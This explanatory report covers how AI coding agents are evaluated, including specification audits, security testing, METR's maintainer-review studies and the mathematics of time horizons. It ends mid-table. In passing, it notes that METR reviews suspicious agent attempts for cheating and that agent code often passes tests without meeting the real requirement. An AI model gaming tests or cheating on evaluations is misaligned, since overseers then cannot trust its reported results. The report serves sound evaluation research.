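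Someone must also check that the specification matches what the user meant. Amrollahi and colleagues argue that this is easier than reviewing tests, because a specification states the intended property directly, while a reviewer has to infer it from test cases. That is reasonable, but reviewers still miss errors. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (Sosso, Arora and Spitters, 2026) used AI agents to audit CLEVER, a benchmark of 161 HumanEval problems with human-written Lean specifications. The audit found errors in 80 of the specifications, and the CLEVER team accepted all of these findings. The best earlier result on the full benchmark was one problem solved out of 161. The audit's agents solved up to 59 under the benchmark's own rules, and up to 96.2% of the problems whose specifications and other fixed parts were sound.

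A high verification rate can also hide missing specifications. Vempaty and colleagues used a published prompt to have Claude Opus 4.7 write Dafny programs for HumanEval. Dafny accepted 99.1% of them, but 94.7% of the accepted programs had no postcondition. Dafny checked that these programs would finish and not misuse data, but not that their answers were right. The prompt's example also had no postcondition, so the model was following the pattern it was given.

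Vempaty and colleagues then tested their own system, which requires postconditions. Of the Rust programs it had fully verified, 11.5% failed hidden tests on one benchmark and 14.8% failed on another. Weak specifications may be a cause, but faults in the tests or in the translation from Dafny to Rust could also explain some failures. Running the specification on correct and incorrect outputs is a more direct check. Of 1,316 programs that had been verified and passed their tests, only 535 (41%) had specifications that also passed this check.

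As another safeguard, Vero lets an agent prove that a specification is impossible to satisfy. This catches contradictory specifications, but not ones that a wrong program can satisfy.

### Property-based testing and security tests

Property-based testing is a compromise between ordinary tests and proofs. The developer states a property that should always hold, and a program generates many inputs to look for one that violates it. For the median, one property is that changing the sign of every number should change the sign of the result. The faulty function returns 3 for [1, 2, 3, 4] and −2 for [−1, −2, −3, −4], so it fails the test. The developer doesn't need to know the right answer for either list.

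A property can be incomplete, just as a postcondition can. A function that returned the mean would pass this check. The rule of three still applies, because the program tries only a sample of inputs. But property-based testing needs no proof, and it can run the real code with its real dependencies. It can also check specifications. Sosso and colleagues report that an earlier study used it to flag 18 of CLEVER's 161 entries as defective, far fewer than the 80 errors their own audit found.

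A specification needs separate security properties, because code can do what the user asked and still be open to attack. *CWEVAL* (Peng, Cui and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark that tests the same code for both function and security. Its 119 tasks cover five programming languages and 31 types of security weakness. In one task, a function must redirect users only to addresses within a given domain, such as example.com. A function that checks whether the address ends in "example.com" passes the functional tests but also accepts "attack-example.com", which an attacker could register.

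GPT-4o wrote working code in 80.8% of attempts, but code that was both working and secure in only 50.2%. Other models from 2024 showed similar gaps. Testing both properties together also prevents a model from scoring well on security by writing code that does nothing useful. Peng and colleagues tested a version of CodeLlama that other researchers had trained to write safer code. Those researchers had measured function and security on separate tasks, where the model looked safer without losing ability. On CWEval, its rate of working code fell from 30.8% to 15.4% after that training, and its rate of code that was both working and secure fell from 13.8% to 7.4%.

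## Review by the people who maintain the code

A project's maintainers may refuse to merge a change that passes every test and has no security weakness if it is undocumented or fits badly with the code around it. METR, which publishes time horizons, has twice compared test results with the judgments of people who reviewed the same changes.

### Fifteen changes reviewed by METR's staff

METR's *Research Update* (2025) covers 18 issues from two large open-source projects. Fifteen come from stdlib-js, a JavaScript library, and three from hypothesis, a tool for property-based testing. The projects' developers had taken between 20 minutes and four hours on each issue, and 1.3 hours on average. METR had an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempt the issues, then ran the tests the developers had written for their own solutions. The agent passed all the tests in 38% of its runs, with a margin of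 error of 19 percentage points.

METR's researchers picked one run per issue at random and had time to review 15 of the 18. Four of the 15 had passed the tests, but none was ready to merge.

| Problem | Runs that failed the tests | Runs that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Main function missing or wrong | 11 of 11 | 1 of 4 |
| Too few tests for the new code | 10 of 11 | 4 of 4 |
| Missing or poor documentation | 8 of 9 | 3 of 4 |
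| Formatting, style-check or type errors | 8 of 11 | 3 of 4 |
| Other poor quality, such as verbose or brittle code | 7 of 11 | 2 of 4 |

One of the passing changes added a stdlib-js function that cuts a piece out of a string without splitting emoji and other characters that are stored in several parts. It passed all 26 of the developers' test cases. But the agent wrote its own code to count the characters instead of using the library's existing function. It also added unnecessary input checks and didn't provide adequate tests and documentation. METR estimated that a person could fix all this in 15 minutes.

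The four passing changes needed an estimated 26 more minutes of work on average, a third of the time the original developers had spent on an average issue. By that measure, the agent had done much of the work. METR calls these estimates very rough, and the people who made them did not maintain either project.

Four passing runs are also too few to estimate how often such changes are usable. Even if a third were usable, a sample of four would include no usable changes about 20% of the time.

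### Four maintainers and 296 changes

METR (2026) repeated the comparison in March 2026 with actual maintainers, on tasks from SWE-bench Verified. Two maintainers of scikit-learn, one of Sphinx and one of pytest reviewed 296 changes by AI agents, covering 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. The human developers' solutions averaged about 17 changed lines, compared with more than 500 in the 2025 study.

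The AI changes came from Epoch AI's runs of five models: the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. METR chose mostly Anthropic models because they had led the benchmark for most of its history. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had passed the tests on 30 of the 95 tasks and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 63. Of the reviewed changes, 265 had passed and 31 had failed. METR used the failed changes only to check whether the tests were rejecting good work.

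The maintainers reviewed the changes on GitHub, in private copies of their projects. They decided whether to accept each change or request revisions, and gave a main reason for each refusal. METR told them that people had written some of the changes, but didn't say which. The blinding was imperfect because AI systems have recognisable habits and a maintainer might remember a change the project had merged. Maintainers often saw several solutions to the same issue, so METR spread these over separate rounds. METR found no sign that maintainers became harsher or more lenient in later rounds.

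The reviews differed from ordinary ones in two ways. The usual automatic checks could not run on the old copies of the projects, so METR told the maintainers that the changes had passed automated tests. It also asked them to overlook missing tests, since nobody had told the agents to write proper ones. This favoured the agents. In the 2025 study, inadequate tests alone would have ruled out all four passing changes.

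### Correcting for inconsistent reviewers

METR mixed in 47 of the human developers' patches, all of which the projects had merged years before. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them. They rated the average human patch as 90% of the way to being mergeable, which suggests that many rejections were over small matters that reviewers disagree about.

METR treats 68% as the standard for full marks and divides each model's acceptance rate by it:

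adjusted rate = share of tasks on which maintainers would merge the model's change ÷ 0.68.

If the maintainers would merge a model's changes on 34% of tasks, its adjusted rate is therefore 50%. Changes that failed the tests count as refused.

On average, the five models passed the tests on about 56% of the tasks. The maintainers' unadjusted acceptance rate was 34.9 points lower, at about 21%, and dividing by 0.68 raises it to about 31%. The maintainers therefore accepted a little over a third of the changes that had passed the tests, or a little over half after the adjustment. METR's summary that maintainers would reject roughly half of these changes uses the adjusted figure. METR gives the adjusted gap between tests and maintainers as 24.2 points, with a standard error of 2.7.

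That standard error leaves out the uncertainty in the 68%, which comes from only 47 patches and could be off by about 13 points in either direction. The gap would be large at either end of that range, about 18 points if the true figure were 55% and about 30 if it were 81%.

METR also assumed that the maintainers would have refused every change that failed the tests. It based this partly on OpenAI's screening of Verified, but OpenAI's February audit had just shown that the screening missed many tests that reject correct work. METR also checked 31 failed changes, covering 27 issues, and found that the tests had wrongly rejected valid work on only one issue. METR did not pick those changes at random, so this is weak evidence that such errors are rare. If they are more common, the maintainers would have accepted more changes than METR assumed, and the gap would be smaller.

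### Why maintainers refused changes

Maintainers could give three main reasons for refusing a change. The change might not fix the issue or might contain bugs, it might break other code, or its quality might be poor, for instance because it was verbose or ignored the project's conventions. METR describes how the mix differed between models:

- Claude 3.7 Sonnet had many more changes accepted than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but it also had more that passed the tests and still failed to do what the issue required.
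- Claude Opus 4 had few more changes accepted than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It failed the tests less often, but many of the additional passing changes were of poor quality.
- Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved on Opus 4 mainly in code quality.
- GPT-5 was substantially worse at code quality than the Anthropic models.

The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* reports that functional errors accounted for a meaningful share of the rejections, so maintainers were not objecting only to style.

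A refused change may still be correct, because maintainers also refuse changes for their style. They refused 15 of the 47 human patches, although all 47 had passed the tests and been merged into the projects. When maintainers reported a bug, they were judging from reading the code, without the project's tests, and METR did not confirm the bug by finding an input on which the change fails.

In live projects, maintainers also reject pull requests for reasons that have little to do with the code. *Why Agentic-PRs Get Rejected* (2026) describes a study by Watanabe and colleagues of 92 rejected pull requests written by Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Most were rejected because of the project's circumstances, for example because there was an alternative solution or the pull request was the wrong size.

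Acceptance does not prove that code is good either. *Quality and Security Signals in AI-Generated Python Refactoring Pull Requests* (2026) examined pull requests in which AI agents tried to reorganise existing code. Maintainers merged 73.5% of them. Many of those merged introduced new warnings from Pylint, a code checker, and some that triggered warnings from Bandit, a security checker, were merged without visible discussion of security. The acceptance rate is about twice METR's unadjusted rate for changes that had passed the tests, but the work was different, and live pull requests can be revised before maintainers decide.

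METR's figure therefore should not be compared with the estimates of false passes on SWE-bench, which count patches that behave incorrectly. Only the maintainers' refusals for bugs, unfixed issues or damage to other code are comparable to those estimates.

### Progress over time

Between the releases of Claude 3.5 Sonnet in mid-2024 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, test scores rose 9.6 points a year faster than maintainers' acceptance. The standard error was 5.5 points, and METR considers this only weak evidence. When METR left out GPT-5, which did not lead the benchmark when it was released, the difference fell to 4.1 points a year, with a standard error of 12.1. For scikit-learn, maintainers' acceptance rose faster than test scores. Five models are too few to tell a steady rise in acceptance from a single jump followed by a plateau.

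The gap appears in all three projects, at 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest. Sphinx and pytest each had only one reviewer, so the pytest figure could reflect strict project standards or a strict reviewer.

### Time horizons with maintainers as the scorer

METR also used the two sets of verdicts to calculate time horizons at the 50% level.

| Model | Horizon according to tests | Horizon according to maintainers |
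|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |

METR describes the difference in time horizon for Claude Sonnet 4.5 as roughly sevenfold, far larger than the difference in success rates. This is possible because success declines only gradually as tasks get longer. For example, if a model's success rate falls by 10 percentage points each time the task length doubles, and stricter scoring lowers the rate by 26 points at every length, then the horizon, the task length at which the model succeeds half the time, falls by 2.6 doublings and becomes about six times shorter.

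The exact horizons are unreliable. SWE-bench Verified has only rough time estimates, such as "15 minutes to 1 hour", and few long tasks, so METR extended its curves beyond most of the data. METR also does not mention adjusting the maintainers' horizons for the 68% baseline. Without that adjustment, maintainers would need to accept a model's patches about three-quarters as often as the human patches for the model to reach the 50% mark, which would explain part of the difference between the maintainers' horizons and the test-based ones. METR is confident that tests overstate the horizon by a large amount, but it does not conclude which horizon grows faster.

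Dividing METR's published time horizons by seven would be a mistake, because they come from a different set of tasks. METR designed those tasks to be self-contained and to have success criteria that a program can check. But METR acknowledges that this makes them cleaner than most paid work, and that agents do substantially worse when people judge the whole result.

The Decoder reports that Joel Becker, one of the study's authors, expects even a tenfold gap to close quickly if AI capabilities keep doubling every three to six months. At that rate, a sevenfold gap would close in 8 to 17 months. This assumes that AI's ability to write code maintainers would accept improves as fast as its ability to write code that passes tests, and METR's data on progress are inconclusive on that point.

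### One attempt and older models

Each agent in the March study submitted one solution and never saw the review. A human contributor who is told to follow the project's naming rules can fix the code and resubmit it, and most of the human patches presumably went through similar discussion before they were merged. METR therefore does not claim that the models could not write acceptable code. It thinks better instructions could solve many of the quality problems, and a maintainer's comments might solve more.

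Claude Sonnet 4.5, the newest model in the study, was more than a year old by the end of 2026. In July 2026, Sun, Ståhl and colleagues at Linköping University tested whether code quality had improved along with test scores. *Do Newer Models Produce Better Patches?* compared Claude Sonnet 4 with Claude Opus 4.6, and DeepSeek R1 with DeepSeek V3.2, on the 300 tasks of SWE-bench Lite. The newer Claude model resolved 133 tasks, up from 108, and the newer DeepSeek model resolved 133, up from 79.

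A newer model might look worse simply because it solves harder tasks, so Sun and colleagues compared only patches for tasks that both models in a pair had resolved. There were 71 such tasks for Claude and 56 for DeepSeek. They used four measures:

- CodeQL, a program that searches code for patterns associated with security, reliability and maintenance problems
- CodeScene, which rates how easy the structure of the code is to maintain
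- processor time while running the tests
- peak memory use while running the tests

None of the four measures improved consistently. The typical difference between the old and new models' patches was zero for both CodeQL and CodeScene. Opus 4.6's patches used about 2% more memory and 0.7% more processor time than Sonnet 4's, differences too small to matter to most users.

This is weak evidence that quality stayed the same. The CodeQL result differed on only five of the 71 Claude tasks, and even if all five had favoured the newer model, the difference would not have been statistically significant. The comparison also leaves out the tasks that only the newer models could solve. The Claude models come from different product lines, so the newer one is not simply a later version of the older one.

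Such tools are also doubtful measures of what maintainers want. Maintainers had merged all of the human developers' patches, yet CodeQL found more problems after the change than before in 50.5% of them, compared with at most 14.8% of any model's patches. CodeScene did not show this contrast. METR's maintainers, by comparison, saw code quality improve between Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. People who know a project can notice that a change duplicates an existing function or puts code in the wrong place, which a general-purpose checker may miss.

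### Whether untidy code slows later work

Maintainers insist on quality partly because they expect poor code to make later changes harder. Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?*, tested whether agent-written code has this effect. They built 100 sequences of three changes from the histories of 50 Python projects. An agent attempted the second and third changes twice, once starting from the developers' version of the earlier changes and once from its own.

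Agents resolved 5.6 percentage points fewer tasks when they built on their own code than when they built on the developers' code. The gap was 14.0 points when every test from earlier in the sequence also had to pass. One agent failed the first task because its code split the input into lines incorrectly. It solved the second task when it started from the developers' code, but failed when it started from its own because it reused the faulty logic.

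Earlier mistakes accounted for nearly all of the gap. When agents built on their own code, about two-thirds of the programs they started from already failed an earlier test. When the starting code passed all the earlier tests and did not already solve the next task, agents did 2.7 points better on their own code than on the developers', a difference that could be due to chance.

This suggests that some of the faults maintainers object to may not hinder an agent that works on the code next. But the projects were small, with a median of 1,744 lines, and three changes may be too few for untidy code to cause trouble. Pan and colleagues measured the effect on agents, while the maintainers in METR's study judged code that people would have to read.

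### Maintainers' standards as a benchmark

Asking maintainers to review every new model's code would be slow and expensive. For FrontierCode, a benchmark from Cognition (the maker of the coding agent Devin), maintainers instead write down their criteria for each task in advance. The scoring combines hidden tests with the maintainers' criteria for correct behaviour, damage to existing functions, style and the project's conventions, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*. Dr. Web's *Schreibt KI wirklich guten Code?* reports that more than 20 maintainers from 36 projects contributed to the first version and spent over 40 hours on each task.

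Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), released in October, has larger tasks and stricter criteria than version 1.1. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 45.5%, down from 54.6%, and GPT-6 Astra scored 42.8%, down from 53.3%. The scores of the six models Cognition compares on both versions were within eight points of each other on the old version and span 22 points on the new one.

A solution scores zero if it fails any criterion that the maintainers consider essential, and otherwise gets partial credit for the rest, so these scores are not the share of changes that a maintainer would merge. The results suggest that current models still often miss standards that maintainers care about, even though Claude Opus 5 passed the tests on nearly every task in SWE-bench Pro V2. But the two benchmarks use different tasks, and Cognition sells a coding agent and ran the evaluation itself. Its claim in *Introducing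 FrontierCode* that the benchmark makes 81% fewer scoring errors than other leading ones also comes from its own analysis.

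## Timing people to build a time horizon

Calculating a time horizon requires a human completion time for every task, and METR's study of maintainers used SWE-bench Verified's rough estimates. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, checked a few of these estimates by hiring programmers to fix the issues. Four tasks that annotators had estimated would take under 15 minutes took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. The annotators had assumed an engineer who had already spent a few hours getting to know the code.

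For its published time horizons, METR pays people to attempt most of its tasks and records how long they take. It then runs AI agents on the same tasks and fits a curve that relates each agent's success to the time people took. Kwa and colleagues at METR introduced this method in March 2025.

### Three collections of tasks

The 2025 version has 170 tasks from three collections.

| Collection | Tasks | Human time | Example |
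|---|---|---|---|
| HCAST (Human-Calibrated Autonomy Software Tasks) | 97 | 1 minute to 30 hours | Write a script that converts data from one format to another, working out the rules from example files (56 minutes) |
| RE-Bench | 7 | 8 hours each | Write prompts and a scaffold that help GPT-3.5 solve as many competition problems as possible in the programming language Rust |
| SWAA (software atomic actions) | 66 | 1 to 30 seconds | Choose which of four files is most likely to contain a password |

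HCAST covers software engineering, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning. Each task has written instructions, any files needed to start, and a program that scores the result. The easiest tasks include looking up a fact on Wikipedia. One of the eight-hour tasks is to achieve a 30-fold speedup in a program that tests share-trading strategies, without changing what the program does.

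RE-Bench contains machine learning research problems with no natural finishing point, because a better result is always possible. In the Rust example, the score is the percentage of 175 new problems that GPT-3.5 solves with the agent's prompts and scaffold.

METR wrote the SWAA tasks to measure early language models. GPT-3 failed every task in the other two collections, so it would have had no measurable horizon without them. METR finished writing the SWAA tasks before testing any AI system on them, so it could not favour questions that AI systems find easy or hard. The three collections together have few tasks that take people between about 15 seconds and four minutes, and METR acknowledges that this limits how well it can measure horizons in that range.

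METR also confirmed that each task was possible by having at least one person complete it from the instructions. SWE-bench had no such check, and many of its tests required details that the issue did not mention. But one person's success doesn't prove that the scorer accepts every correct solution, and METR later repaired or removed some tasks with confusing instructions or faulty scoring.

### Who the baseliners are and what they are told

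METR calls the people it times "baseliners". They are professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, with about five years of relevant experience on average, and most attended one of the world's top 100 universities. The 2025 paper uses more than 800 of their attempts, which took 2,529 hours in total.

For HCAST, baseliners work in the same computing environment as the agents and generally get the same instructions and tools. METR asks them to finish as quickly as possible and pays bonuses for succeeding and for being faster than other baseliners. It records their screens and audio to prevent cheating and throws out attempts that used forbidden AI tools.

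RE-Bench baseliners instead had eight hours to get the best score they could, and METR let them use AI tools. METR counts every RE-Bench task as eight hours long. An agent has to match the average score of the people who spent between seven and nine hours on the task.

For SWAA, METR staff answered the questions in a web application that timed only how long they took to read each question and choose an answer. METR's usual set-up adds from a few seconds to tens of seconds, which would make a two-second task impossible to time.

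Some of this overhead remains in the HCAST times. METR watched recordings of 50 attempts and found that on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people often spent a quarter to three-quarters of the time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer. A ten-minute task may therefore include only a few minutes of work on the problem itself.

### Combining the successful times

When several baseliners complete a task, METR takes the geometric mean of their times, which is the nth root of the product of their n times. If one person takes an hour and another takes four, the geometric mean is √(1 × 4) = 2 hours, while the ordinary mean is 2.5 hours.

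The geometric mean suits these data because people take twice the typical time about as often as they take half of it. Kwa and colleagues found that the geometric mean predicted AI systems' success better than the ordinary mean. METR (2026) estimates that using the ordinary mean would make the human times about 25% longer.

METR leaves out failed attempts, although baseliners succeeded in only 286 of 558 attempts on HCAST and RE-Bench. Kwa and colleagues argue that people often failed for reasons that do not apply to AI systems. Some lacked the right expertise, and others seemed to get bored or be interrupted. The payment scheme also encouraged people to give up early on a hard task and move to one where they expected to earn more.

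Leaving out failures makes tasks look shorter than they are. Suppose four people attempt a task, two finish in two hours, and the other two give up after six. METR would record two hours, although a typical person would probably need longer. This matters most for long tasks, on which baseliners often succeeded less than half the time. If METR underestimates how long these tasks take, it also underestimates the horizons of agents that complete them.

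Because of these failures, METR's baseliners also have a 50% time horizon of only about 1.5 hours, calculated in the same way as an agent's, even though METR paid them for up to eight hours per task. Kwa and colleagues think the payment scheme makes this figure artificially low. An agent with a two-hour horizon has therefore not necessarily overtaken the people who were timed.

### Tasks without a valid human time

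METR has no usable completion time for some tasks, because nobody attempted them or nobody succeeded. A METR researcher then estimates the time, sometimes with an expert's advice. The estimate may draw on how long staff took while checking the task, or on measured times for similar tasks.

In the 2025 paper, 21 tasks had estimated times. According to Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, 29% of the 228 tasks in METR's January 2026 version had estimated times. Typically, about four people attempted each task.

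Both measured and estimated times are imprecise. When METR compared different people's times on the same task, about 80% were within a factor of three of the task's true length, as judged from the average of the successful times. Researchers' estimates were within a factor of four of the times baseliners later took in 80% of cases, so a task estimated at two hours might take 30 minutes or eight hours. Measured times are more reliable when several people succeed. Based on METR's figures, the geometric mean of four successful times would be within a factor of about 1.6 of the true length in 80% of cases.

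### Six attempts per task

To evaluate an agent, METR first chooses a scaffold and fixes any technical problems on a small, separate set of tasks. According to its page of current measurements, METR then runs the agent six times on each task in the main suite, down from eight in the 2025 paper. Each attempt starts from scratch and has limits on time and tokens, the small pieces of text that a language model reads and writes.

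METR counts every attempt as a pass or a fail. Many HCAST tasks have only two outcomes. Others have scores between 0 and 1, and an attempt passes if it reaches the score baseliners were aiming for. An agent that passes four of its six attempts has a success rate of 67% on that task. Before calculating the horizon, reviewers check suspicious attempts for cheating and make sure the agent had enough tokens.

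When Kwa and colleagues gave partial credit, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's time horizon was nearly two hours, about twice as long as when they converted each score to a pass or fail, as they usually do. They think partial credit overstates what recent models can do, because getting half marks on average is easier than matching a person half the time.

### From success rates to a horizon

Agents usually succeed less often on tasks that take people longer. METR describes this decline with a logistic curve, which is S-shaped when we plot it against the logarithm of human time:

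p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b).

Here t is a task's human time, and p(t) is the predicted probability that the agent succeeds. The other two numbers, h and b, describe the agent. Its 50% time horizon is h. When t equals h, t/h is 1, so the probability is 1/2. The steepness, b, determines how quickly the probability of success falls as tasks get longer.

METR chooses the values of h and b that make the agent's observed passes and failures most probable. If an agent passes nearly every task under an hour and fails nearly every task over four hours, the fit will give a horizon of about two hours and a large b. If its success rate declines more gradually as tasks get longer, b will be smaller.

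The method comes from item response theory, a set of statistical techniques for analysing exams. Examiners usually work out how hard a question is from how many people get it wrong. METR instead measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes a human, so it can calculate each agent's horizon separately, and testing a new agent does not change the horizons of earlier ones.

We can use the curve to find the horizon at any reliability p. Setting p(t) equal to p and rearranging gives

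p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

(t/h)^b = 1/p − 1

t = h(1/p − 1)^(1/b).

For the 80% horizon, 1/p − 1 is 0.25. If h is 120 minutes and b is 1, the 80% horizon is 120 × 0.25 = 30 minutes. If b is 0.6, it is 120 × 0.25^(1/0.6), or about 12 minutes.

| Human time | Predicted success if b = 1 | Predicted success if b = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 12 minutes | 91% | 80% |
| 30 minutes | 80% | 70% |
| 1 hour | 67% | 60% |
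| 2 hours | 50% | 50% |
| 4 hours | 33% | 40% |
| 8 hours | 20% | 30% |

Both agents have a 50% horizon of two hours, but the second succeeds less often on short tasks and more often on long ones. In the 2025 paper, 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, which corresponds to b between about 0.8 and 1.

The 80% horizon is read from a curve set by only two numbers, so results on tasks of any length can change it. If an agent improves only on eight-hour tasks, the fitted curve becomes flatter, and the agent's 80% horizon may fall even though it has not become worse at any task. METR acknowledges this problem and would prefer a more flexible curve, but it has too few tasks to fit one well.

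### Related tasks and the margin of error

Some tasks are variations on each other, such as making crossword puzzles of different sizes. An agent that can make one puzzle can probably make others, so ten crossword tasks provide less evidence than ten unrelated tasks. METR groups such tasks into families and weights each task by 1/√n, where n is the number of tasks in its family.

Each task in a family of n tasks has a weight of 1/√n, so the family's total weight is √n. A family of 16 tasks therefore counts four times as much as a single unrelated task, rather than 16 times. This is a compromise between treating all tasks equally and treating all families equally. METR found that removing the weights changed its results by less than 10%.

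To estimate the margin of error, METR uses a bootstrap, which means recalculating the horizon on many random samples of its own data:

1. Draw families at random from the roughly 80 in the suite, allowing the same family to be drawn more than once.
2. Draw tasks in the same way from each chosen family.
3. Draw attempts in the same way from each chosen task.
4. Fit the curve to this sample and record the horizon.

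Kwa and colleagues repeated this 10,000 times. The 95% confidence interval is the range containing the middle 95% of the results. In January 2026, for example, METR estimated a horizon of 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, with an interval from 170 to 729 minutes.

The interval is so wide mainly because the result depends on which tasks are in the suite. Two tasks that take a person the same time can differ greatly in how hard they are for an AI system, and only about 230 tasks cover the range from one second to 30 hours. Running the agent more often on the same tasks would not narrow the interval much.

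METR also has too few tasks that the strongest agents fail. It needs these failures to locate the task length at which success drops below 50%, so the upper end of the interval is especially uncertain. For Claude Opus 4.5, the interval extends 409 minutes above the estimate but only 150 minutes below it. One of the 2025 paper's main authors wrote for METR that they had no idea whether the true figure behind an earlier estimate of 4 hours 49 minutes was 3.5 or 6.5 hours.

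Comparisons between agents are somewhat more precise, because all of them attempt the same tasks. If the suite contains unusually easy tasks, every agent's horizon rises. For the same reason, the rate of growth is more certain than any single horizon. Even so, METR advises against reading much into whether a new model is 10% or 20% ahead of the previous best.

The bootstrap does not account for errors in the human times, many of which are rough estimates, or for the possibility that the logistic curve is the wrong shape.

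### Why METR does not report a 99% horizon

The formula gives a 99% horizon for any agent. If the 50% horizon is 120 minutes, the 99% horizon is 73 seconds when b is 1 but about three seconds when b is 0.6. This figure depends heavily on the shape of the curve at very high success rates, which METR has too few tasks to check.

METR estimates that a direct measurement would need about 300 very different tasks for each range of task lengths, more than its entire suite contains. By the rule of three, an agent that passed one attempt at each of 300 randomly chosen tasks could still have a failure rate of about 1%.

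Measuring a 99% horizon would also require almost perfect scoring. If 2% of tasks were impossible to pass, no agent could reach 99% at any length. The audits of SWE-bench Verified show how hard it is to meet this standard. The tasks would also have to be very short, and METR finds such tasks harder to design and time.

METR expects horizons at higher reliability to grow at a similar rate, because the 50% and 80% trends are so alike. That is plausible, but nobody can tell from it how long a task they can safely hand over. METR notes that some work is worth automating only if the success rate is at least 98%.

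### What Time Horizon 1.1 changed

By late 2025, the best agents were completing most of METR's tasks. In January 2026, METR released Time Horizon 1.1, with more tasks and new software for running them.

| | Original version | Time Horizon 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 170 | 228 |
| Tasks of eight hours or more | 14 | 31 |
| Long tasks with measured human times | 6 | 5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5's horizon | 289 minutes | 320 minutes |
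| Its 95% confidence interval | 110 to 1,268 minutes | 170 to 729 minutes |

METR added 73 tasks, all from HCAST, and removed 15. It also changed the instructions, scoring or human time of another 53. The revised suite has 157 tasks from HCAST, 66 from SWAA and five from RE-Bench.

Adding more long tasks made the interval for Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon much narrower, but this overstates the gain in precision. Researchers estimated the human times for 26 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and the interval doesn't account for errors in those estimates. If researchers consistently overestimated how long these tasks take people, METR would overestimate the horizons of the strongest agents too.

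The revision also showed how much a model's measured horizon depends on the choice of tasks. GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 to 214 minutes, while the horizon of one version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 to 3.6 minutes, slightly below its original confidence interval. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty, because it had no strict rule for selecting them.

Changing the evaluation software had less effect. METR replaced its own software, Vivaria, with UK AISI's Inspect. When METR ran five models on the original tasks in both, GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better in Vivaria, perhaps because its scaffold suited them. The other three showed no clear difference.

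On 20 November 2026, METR published a newer set of tasks than Time Horizon 1.1 in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). The update adds more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one new task, AI systems design evaluations, and METR's researchers judge those evaluations. This lets METR test work that a program cannot score, but the results then depend on the researchers' judgement.

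### Common misreadings

The two hours in a two-hour horizon are human time, though people often take them to mean that an agent can work alone for that long. METR does not publish how long agents take, because this varies with the company that runs the model and with the set-up. Human time is also not a guide to what an agent's work costs. In the 2025 paper, more than 80% of agents' successful attempts cost less than a tenth of what a software engineer would earn for the same work.

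A second mistake is to assume that the person in the definition is an experienced member of staff. Kwa and colleagues tested how much experience with a project matters by using issues from one of METR's own code repositories. They compared the times of the people who maintained the code with those of outside baseliners on four issues:

| Issue | Maintainer | Baseliner | Baseliner's score out of 1 |
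|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 minutes | 81 minutes | 1 |
| 8 | 20 minutes | 113 minutes | 0.25 |
| 9, second part | 5 minutes | 69 minutes | 1 |
| 11 | 5 minutes | 93 minutes | 0.75 |

The baseliners took between 5 and 18 times as long, and one of them still produced a solution that needed changes before it could be merged. For the second part of issue 9, the baseliner worked on a slightly different version. Issue 11 required only simple comments in ten files, but GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 failed to complete it in about 30 attempts.

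The AI systems did roughly as well as the baseliners' times would predict, but worse than the maintainers' times would. An agent with a one-hour horizon may therefore struggle with work that an experienced colleague finishes in five minutes. But four issues are too few to give a reliable ratio, and the gap is probably smaller on METR's main tasks, which it designed to require little knowledge of a particular project.

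The 50% success rate is an overall rate for tasks of a given length, not an even chance on every task or certain success on half of them. METR gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes by an early estimate. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

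If GPT-5 had a 50% chance of passing on each attempt, six attempts at the same task would all have the same result only about 3% of the time. Nguyen and Fithian found a similar pattern across 26 AI systems and all 228 tasks. In 83% of cases, an AI system either passed all of its attempts at a task or failed all of them. A version of METR's curve that treats the attempts as independent predicts this in only about 60% of cases.

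Rerunning an agent after it fails is therefore less useful than a 50% success rate suggests. In METR's example, GPT-5 had mixed results on a third of the tasks. Repeated attempts could help with those, but even someone who could always recognise a correct solution would get one for only about two-thirds of all the tasks.

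## What time-horizon measurements have found

Between March 2023 and early 2026, the longest 50% time horizon that METR had measured rose more than 250-fold, from under four minutes for OpenAI's GPT-4 to at least 16 hours for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. Errors in the human completion times could not explain a rise that large. The rate of growth is less certain, because it depends on which models and tasks METR includes, and because recent agents complete many of its hardest tasks.

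### The series from GPT-4 to Claude Mythos Preview

The values below are for Time Horizon 1.1, the task set METR introduced in January 2026. METR corrected a calculation error on 3 March 2026, and the last column shows which values predate the correction.

| Model | Released | 50% horizon | 95% interval | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, first version | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes | before |
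| GPT-4, later version | November 2023 | 3.6 minutes | 1.6 to 7.5 minutes | before |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 5 minutes | 3 to 10 minutes | before |
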